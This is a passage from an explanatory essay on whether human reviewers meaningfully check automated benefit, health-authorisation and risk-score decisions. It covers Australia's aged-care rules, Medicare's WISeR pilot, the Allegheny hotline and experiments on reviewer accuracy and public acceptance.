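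Amending an assessment makes sense if the assessor wrote down the wrong answer. If every answer is right and the funding level is still too low, the assessor has nothing she can honestly amend. She may be tempted to exaggerate a difficulty until the algorithm gives the level she thinks correct, which would leave the department with worse data and no record that she disagreed. A documented override would keep the answers accurate and record her disagreement.

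In June 2026 the opposition's health spokeswoman, Senator Anne Ruston, was promoting a bill to restore the override, according to HelloCare (2026). Accounts from later that summer still describe the prohibition as in force.

The present rule for disability support is harder to establish. When the government was responding to the Robodebt report, Bill Shorten, then the responsible minister, rejected the nickname "Roboplanning" for the National Disability Insurance Agency's automated assessments. He said that the assessments kept a human in the loop and that staff could modify plans by hand, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. His assurance was about the system at that time, and it does not show what staff may do now or how often they ever modified a plan.

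According to the article in The New Daily, a reviewer of Australia's newer automated assessments, even at the Administrative Review Tribunal, can also only order another assessment and have the system decide again. If that is right, an appeal can correct the inputs but not the method. A claimant could win her appeal and still get the same result because the assessment's questions leave out her circumstances.

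### A clinician for every denial

WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, has a stricter rule about human involvement. It is a pilot within Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people over 65, and it began in six states on 1 January 2026. For certain treatments, a doctor or hospital can ask for approval in advance. If they don't, the claim goes through a medical review before Medicare pays it, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. Private contractors use AI to help assess the requests. Advance approval, known as *prior authorisation*, is common among private insurers but rare in traditional Medicare, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*.

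A contractor may not deny a request based on the software's output alone. According to CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, an appropriately licensed clinician must medically review every denial, which CMS calls a "non-affirmation", before it is issued. Approvals need no such review, because a mistaken approval costs only money and does not deprive the patient of treatment.

However, the contractors have a financial interest in the outcome, because their payment depends on a percentage of the savings from reduced spending, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). CMS believes this will not encourage denials, because it monitors them and can cut a contractor's payments or remove it from the pilot. If CMS finds wrong denials mainly through complaints and appeals, it will miss those of patients who give up. A clinician whose employer earns more when Medicare spends less also faces a pressure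 that the housing clerk does not.

Lawsuits against private Medicare insurers suggest how such a review could become nominal. In *Barrows v. Humana* (2025), patients allege that staff who departed from the predictions of an algorithm called nH Predict faced discipline or dismissal, and that over 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed. The court has not tested these claims, which concern another programme, and the people who appeal are not a random sample. But if an insurer punished clinicians for disagreeing with an algorithm, they would very rarely override it, even with full formal power to do so.

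There appears to be no published figure for how often WISeR's clinicians reject a proposed denial or how long they spend reviewing one. The digital rights group EFF has sued for records of the pilot under freedom of information law and says little is known about the contractors' systems. CMS counts inaccurate determinations as poor performance, so it must have some way of judging accuracy. Publishing the results would answer much of the criticism.

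The available figures measure waiting times. The *WISeR Snapshot Report*, from the office of Senator Cantwell, a critic of the pilot, gives data from the University of Washington's hospital system in April 2026. Approvals there took 15 to 20 days, compared with one day for urgent requests and three for standard ones before the pilot. CMS's target is 72 hours for requests sent through a contractor's portal. A request can wait three weeks and then get eight seconds of a clinician's attention, so the delays are not evidence of careful review. Several members of Congress have introduced a bill to repeal the pilot's authorisation, according to the Revolving Door Project's *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government* (2026).

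### Rates known and unknown

The largest American benefits agencies are among the hardest to assess. The Revolving Door Project notes that Veterans Affairs has an automated claims process for its $195 billion disability programme. The federal inventory does not record how often staff there or at Social Security change a result, but either agency may publish a figure elsewhere, so the table lists both rates as "not established".

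The Michigan percentages in the table are shares of fraud findings later reversed, not the program's error rate across all the claims it checked. An override rate would be meaningless where the reviewer had no power to change the result, and these cases are marked in the table.

| System | What a person could change | Override rate | Known error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, program alone (2013–15) | Nothing before the finding | Not applicable | 85% of fraud findings reversed |
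| Michigan, referred to an investigator (2013–15) | The finding, but under the same logic trees | Not established | 44% of fraud findings reversed |
| Poland, profiles of the unemployed (2014–19) | The profile, reportedly | Reportedly under 1%, unconfirmed | Not established |
| Australia, Robodebt's first online version | Nothing before the debt notice | Not applicable | Not established, though the method was unlawful |
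| Australia, aged care at home (since 2025) | The answers, but not the funding level | Not applicable | Not established |
| Australia, disability support | The plan, according to a former minister; present rule not established | Not established | Not established |
| US Medicare, WISeR (since 2026) | Any proposed denial, which a clinician must review | None found | Not established |
| US Social Security and Veterans Affairs | Not established | Not established | Not established |

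## Experiments on reviewers and on public acceptance

Apart from Michigan's, the benefits systems above have no established error rate, so nobody outside them can tell how many mistakes their reviewers catch. Researchers can avoid this problem by using past cases with recorded outcomes. They show a machine's recommendation to some people and not to others, then compare how often each group is right. Many of these experiments use members of the public as reviewers. Studies of officials doing their ordinary work have more mixed results.

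### Lay people and risk scores

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. The researchers also showed 304 randomly chosen participants a program's risk score for each defendant. The defendants were real, and courts had released all of them, so the researchers knew what each one did next.

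A false positive is a prediction that a defendant would do one of these things when he did neither. The false positive rate was 17.7 per cent for people without the score, 14.8 per cent for people who saw it and 10.1 per cent for the program alone. Seeing the score therefore helped, but it gave people less than half of the improvement they could have had by copying the program. Over their 25 cases, 24 per cent of the people who saw the score did better than the program and 64 per cent did worse.

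Participants were also poor judges of their own performance and the program's. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to predict, and their ratings of the program's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on their own cases. This is a problem for any arrangement that relies on overrides, because a reviewer has to be able to tell when the program is wrong.

Their mistakes also differed by the defendant's race. When the score was higher than the estimates of people who had not seen it, it influenced predictions about black defendants about 26 per cent more strongly than those about white defendants. Participants also made predictions above the score for 30 per cent of black defendants and 22 per cent of white ones, partly because they reacted to prior arrests and convictions, which the program had already counted.

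The design made it hard for anyone to do better than the program. The profiles contained the five facts the program used, plus race and gender, so participants had almost no information that the program lacked. The housing clerk, by contrast, has payslips he could check. Half of the participants finished in twelve minutes or less, which is under thirty seconds a case, and the most they could earn was about four dollars.

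A score can also change people's decisions without making their predictions worse. In another experiment, 2,140 lay people made simulated decisions on pretrial detention and government loans. Seeing a risk score made them give more weight to risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent and reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 per cent. A housing clerk who sees a fraud score on every file might likewise become stricter about doubtful claims, although the legislature has not changed the test. A detection rate would not show this, because the score could be perfectly accurate.

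### Deference to machines and to stereotypes

Two experiments on the evaluation of schoolteachers tested whether people defer to machines in particular or to any advice. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias, since participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert.

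The comparison would also have shown no difference if participants had followed both kinds of advice too readily, so it does not show that they weighed the evidence well. If people treat both kinds of advice alike, replacing the housing software with a junior examiner's draft would not make the clerk more careful when signing off.

In the second experiment, the teacher's ethnic background also varied, and participants showed *selective adherence*, a tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. They were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Trained officials may not behave the same way, but if they do, an overall detection rate could hide the disparity. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups, and clerks catch 60 of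 the mistakes in the first group and 40 in the second. Review would then leave 40 wrongful refusals in the first group and 60 in the second, although the program had treated the groups equally.

### People and AI together

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on the task, so it helps to look at many experiments together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. It covered 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis.

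Both analyses report *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. A value of −0.35 means people working with AI scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than whatever they were compared with.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
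| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Both rows can be true of the same office. Suppose clerks alone decide 70 per cent of claims correctly, the program alone 90 per cent, and the two together 80 per cent. A department that compares the combination with clerks alone will report a gain of ten points, even though the program alone would be ten points more accurate still. To find out whether the reviewer adds accuracy, the department has to test the program alone, and only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included such a test.

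In the 2024 analysis, combining people and AI improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore likely to reduce accuracy in the cases where an agency has the most reason to adopt software.

These averages cannot predict what will happen in a particular benefits office. In the 2026 analysis, over 90 per cent of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments, not chance. Using the better of the two in each experiment also makes the comparison slightly unfair, because luck will sometimes make one look better than it is. AI agents reviewed the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. The analysis also left out programs that follow fixed rules, such as Michigan's, and covered all kinds of joint work, not just checking.

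Some of its findings are still useful for an official who reviews a language model's drafts. People and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that the housing software should add up the payslips and leave the clerk to decide whether a large payment was back pay, rather than answer the whole question for him to approve. People recruited through sites like Mechanical Turk also gained less from AI than other participants, so experiments on them may understate how much trained staff would gain.

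### A hotline with faulty scores

A technical fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, led to something close to an experiment on trained staff. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017. Hotline staff decided whether each report of possible abuse or neglect needed an investigation. From August 2016, they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20. If the program predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval.

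For some time, faulty database queries fed zeros into the program, so some of the scores on the screen were wrong, an error that researchers could not ethically have introduced on purpose.

Staff coped best with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. This appears to have been the right choice, since more than half of the calls with understated scores that they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the other calls they investigated.

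Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those that should not have had the label. This nine-point difference is a better indication of how well they could tell a wrong label from a right one than the 43 per cent of wrongly labelled calls they declined to investigate. They declined about a third of all labelled calls, often perhaps for reasons the score did not cover, such as a recent investigation.

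Staff did take the program into account, since they investigated more of the highest-risk calls and fewer of the low-risk ones once it was in use. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why staff also resisted many of the wrong scores, but they suggest several reasons, most of which do not apply to the housing clerk in practice.

| | Hotline staff | Housing clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Information the program did not have | What the caller told them | Whatever the claimant would say if anyone asked her |
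| Original records | Available, with the correct values, while the score was wrong | Payslips that he does not open |
| Practice without the program | They had made these decisions before it arrived | None, if he joined after it did |
| Time | Enough to look at the records | Eight seconds |
| Power to disagree | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for mandatory calls | Yes, on paper |

The third row may matter more over time. Staff who learned the job without a score know how to read the records themselves, but their replacements may never have had to. A housing department could address this by training new clerks on claims without showing them the program's proposals.

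In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differed from the score the program should have calculated. Many of the differences were small, and the correct score could itself have been a bad prediction. Because the researchers looked back at decisions already made, they cannot say which of the staff's advantages mattered most.

### Officials who were hardly swayed

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with admissions officers at a selective American university. In 2022 the officers used a score from 1 to 10 to help them sort 19,545 applications. The researchers built two programs that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants. For each application, they chose at random which program's score the officers saw.

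Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the officers had simply followed the score, applicants would have done much better when the higher one happened to appear, so the result rules out rubber-stamping. The score may still have had some influence, because only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted. An increase of 0.42 points would raise their chances by about a tenth, and the margin of error allows for an effect of about a quarter.

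The officers had essays, recommendation letters and a tradition of weighing applications as a whole. No one was admitted or rejected by default because of a score, whereas the housing clerk starts from a proposed refusal that takes effect with one click. The experiment did not measure whether the officers made good decisions, since there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit.

A benefits department with two equally good programs could use this method by showing clerks one program's proposal, chosen at random, and looking at the claims on which the programs disagreed. If the clerks' decisions always matched the proposal they were shown, their review would be adding nothing. Unlike a blind audit, this test would not require anyone to establish the right answer first.

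Judges have not followed scores blindly either. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) developed a method for testing risk scores when a person makes the final decision, and applied it to a randomised trial of a pretrial score for judges. It reports that giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards.

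But reviewers who depart from a machine's recommendation do not always improve on it. Lee and colleagues describe two studies with opposite results. In Allegheny County, the program alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which black and white children were investigated, and hotline staff reduced it to 9 per cent. In Kentucky, judges overrode bail recommendations to impose harsher conditions more often for black defendants than for comparable white ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human error had produced some wrong recommendations. Judges tended to discount those that were too harsh but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences.

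Sele and Chugunova, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that people whose only job was to monitor a program's recommendations were less likely to step in on the least accurate ones. Such a reviewer may override the program fairly often and still leave its worst mistakes in place.

### Whether better procedures help

Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the machine's can make them more careful. Researchers call techniques that force people to think first *cognitive forcing functions*. *To Trust or to Think*, which Green cites, concludes that these can reduce overreliance on AI. But people who rely on AI less may reject its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

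Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* again used Mechanical Turk participants, this time to test several ways of presenting a risk score and organising the task, for both pretrial release and loans. Almost every version made people's predictions more accurate. But participants could not judge the score's accuracy, adjust their reliance to how well it was performing, or avoid racial bias under any of them. Their predictions seem to have improved because they moved towards a fairly good score, not because they noticed when it was bad.

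Evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is mixed. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but Green and Chen cite earlier research in which different explanations made no difference to accuracy. The hotline program gave no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying its inputs might have helped staff spot the fault, or might have led them to trust the summary and stop opening the records.

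Showing reviewers how uncertain a result is could direct their attention to the right files. The two admissions programs differed most on applicants in the middle of the range, where the decision was hardest. A housing department could run two programs and send the claims on which they differ to its most experienced clerks. This would not catch a mistake common to both, and two programs written by the same team might well treat back pay the same way.

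Requiring reviewers to give reasons when they agree has some indirect support. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to answer to others showed less automation bias, while time pressure and complicated tasks made overreliance worse. Yet agencies often demand more from reviewers who disagree. The hotline required a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label, and consultants in Michigan proposed something similar for fraud findings. A department that wants real checking should make rejecting a proposal at least as easy as accepting it.

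If the housing clerk decided just ten files before seeing the program's answer, and spent ten minutes on each, he would have two minutes for each of his other files in an eight-hour day. Before choosing a procedure, a department could test it on old claims. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) describes a survey that could serve as a model. It examined the effect of asking lay people for a provisional answer before showing them a score, and how long they spent on the task. The department would need to use its own clerks and the kinds of mistakes its program makes.

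### What a human name does for acceptance

People may accept the same decision more readily if they think a person made it. In an online experiment, participants judged predictions of whether borrowers would repay loans. The researchers attributed identical predictions to a statistical model in some cases and to a human analyst in others. Participants consistently rated the predictions attributed to the model as less fair and harder to interpret. When the predictions were biased against a group, the difference tended to grow, because participants judged the model more harshly for the same mistake.

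The loan experiment changed only who was named as the decision-maker, so better predictions can't explain the analyst's higher ratings. It compared a model with an analyst and did not test an automated decision that a person had approved, so it doesn't prove that a sign-off reassures people. A housing department might still get a similar benefit from adding "an officer has reviewed your claim" to its letters.

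A direct test would use at least three versions of the same refusal letter. The first would tell the claimant that a program had made the decision, the second would add that an officer had reviewed the claim, and the third would add that the officer had approved the refusal eight seconds after opening the file. If acceptance rose with the second letter and fell again with the third, the sign-off would have reassured people only because they imagined a more careful review. If acceptance stayed high with the third, people might value having a named person to complain to, even if that person had done very little.

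Such a survey would still call for caution, because its respondents would only be imagining a refusal. Someone who has not lost her rent money may care more about who signed the letter than a real claimant would. A real claimant is likely to care a good deal about whether she was entitled to the allowance.

Even strong and well-informed acceptance would not make a decision lawful or correct. Anyone who trusted the signature on the humanities grant notices would have accepted a cancellation that a court later held unlawful. Acceptance is also poor evidence of accuracy, since most people see only their own result and a line or two of reasons. Failure to object is even weaker evidence, because some people learn of a decision too late to appeal, as many did in Michigan.

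The loan experiment also shows that people can distrust a decision for the wrong reason. If they rate a machine's prediction as less fair than an identical one from a person, an agency could lose public support by switching to a more accurate program and regain it by adding a reviewer who makes the results worse. Such an agency has a reason to publish its error rates with and without the reviewer, so that people can judge the decisions by their accuracy as well as by who made them.
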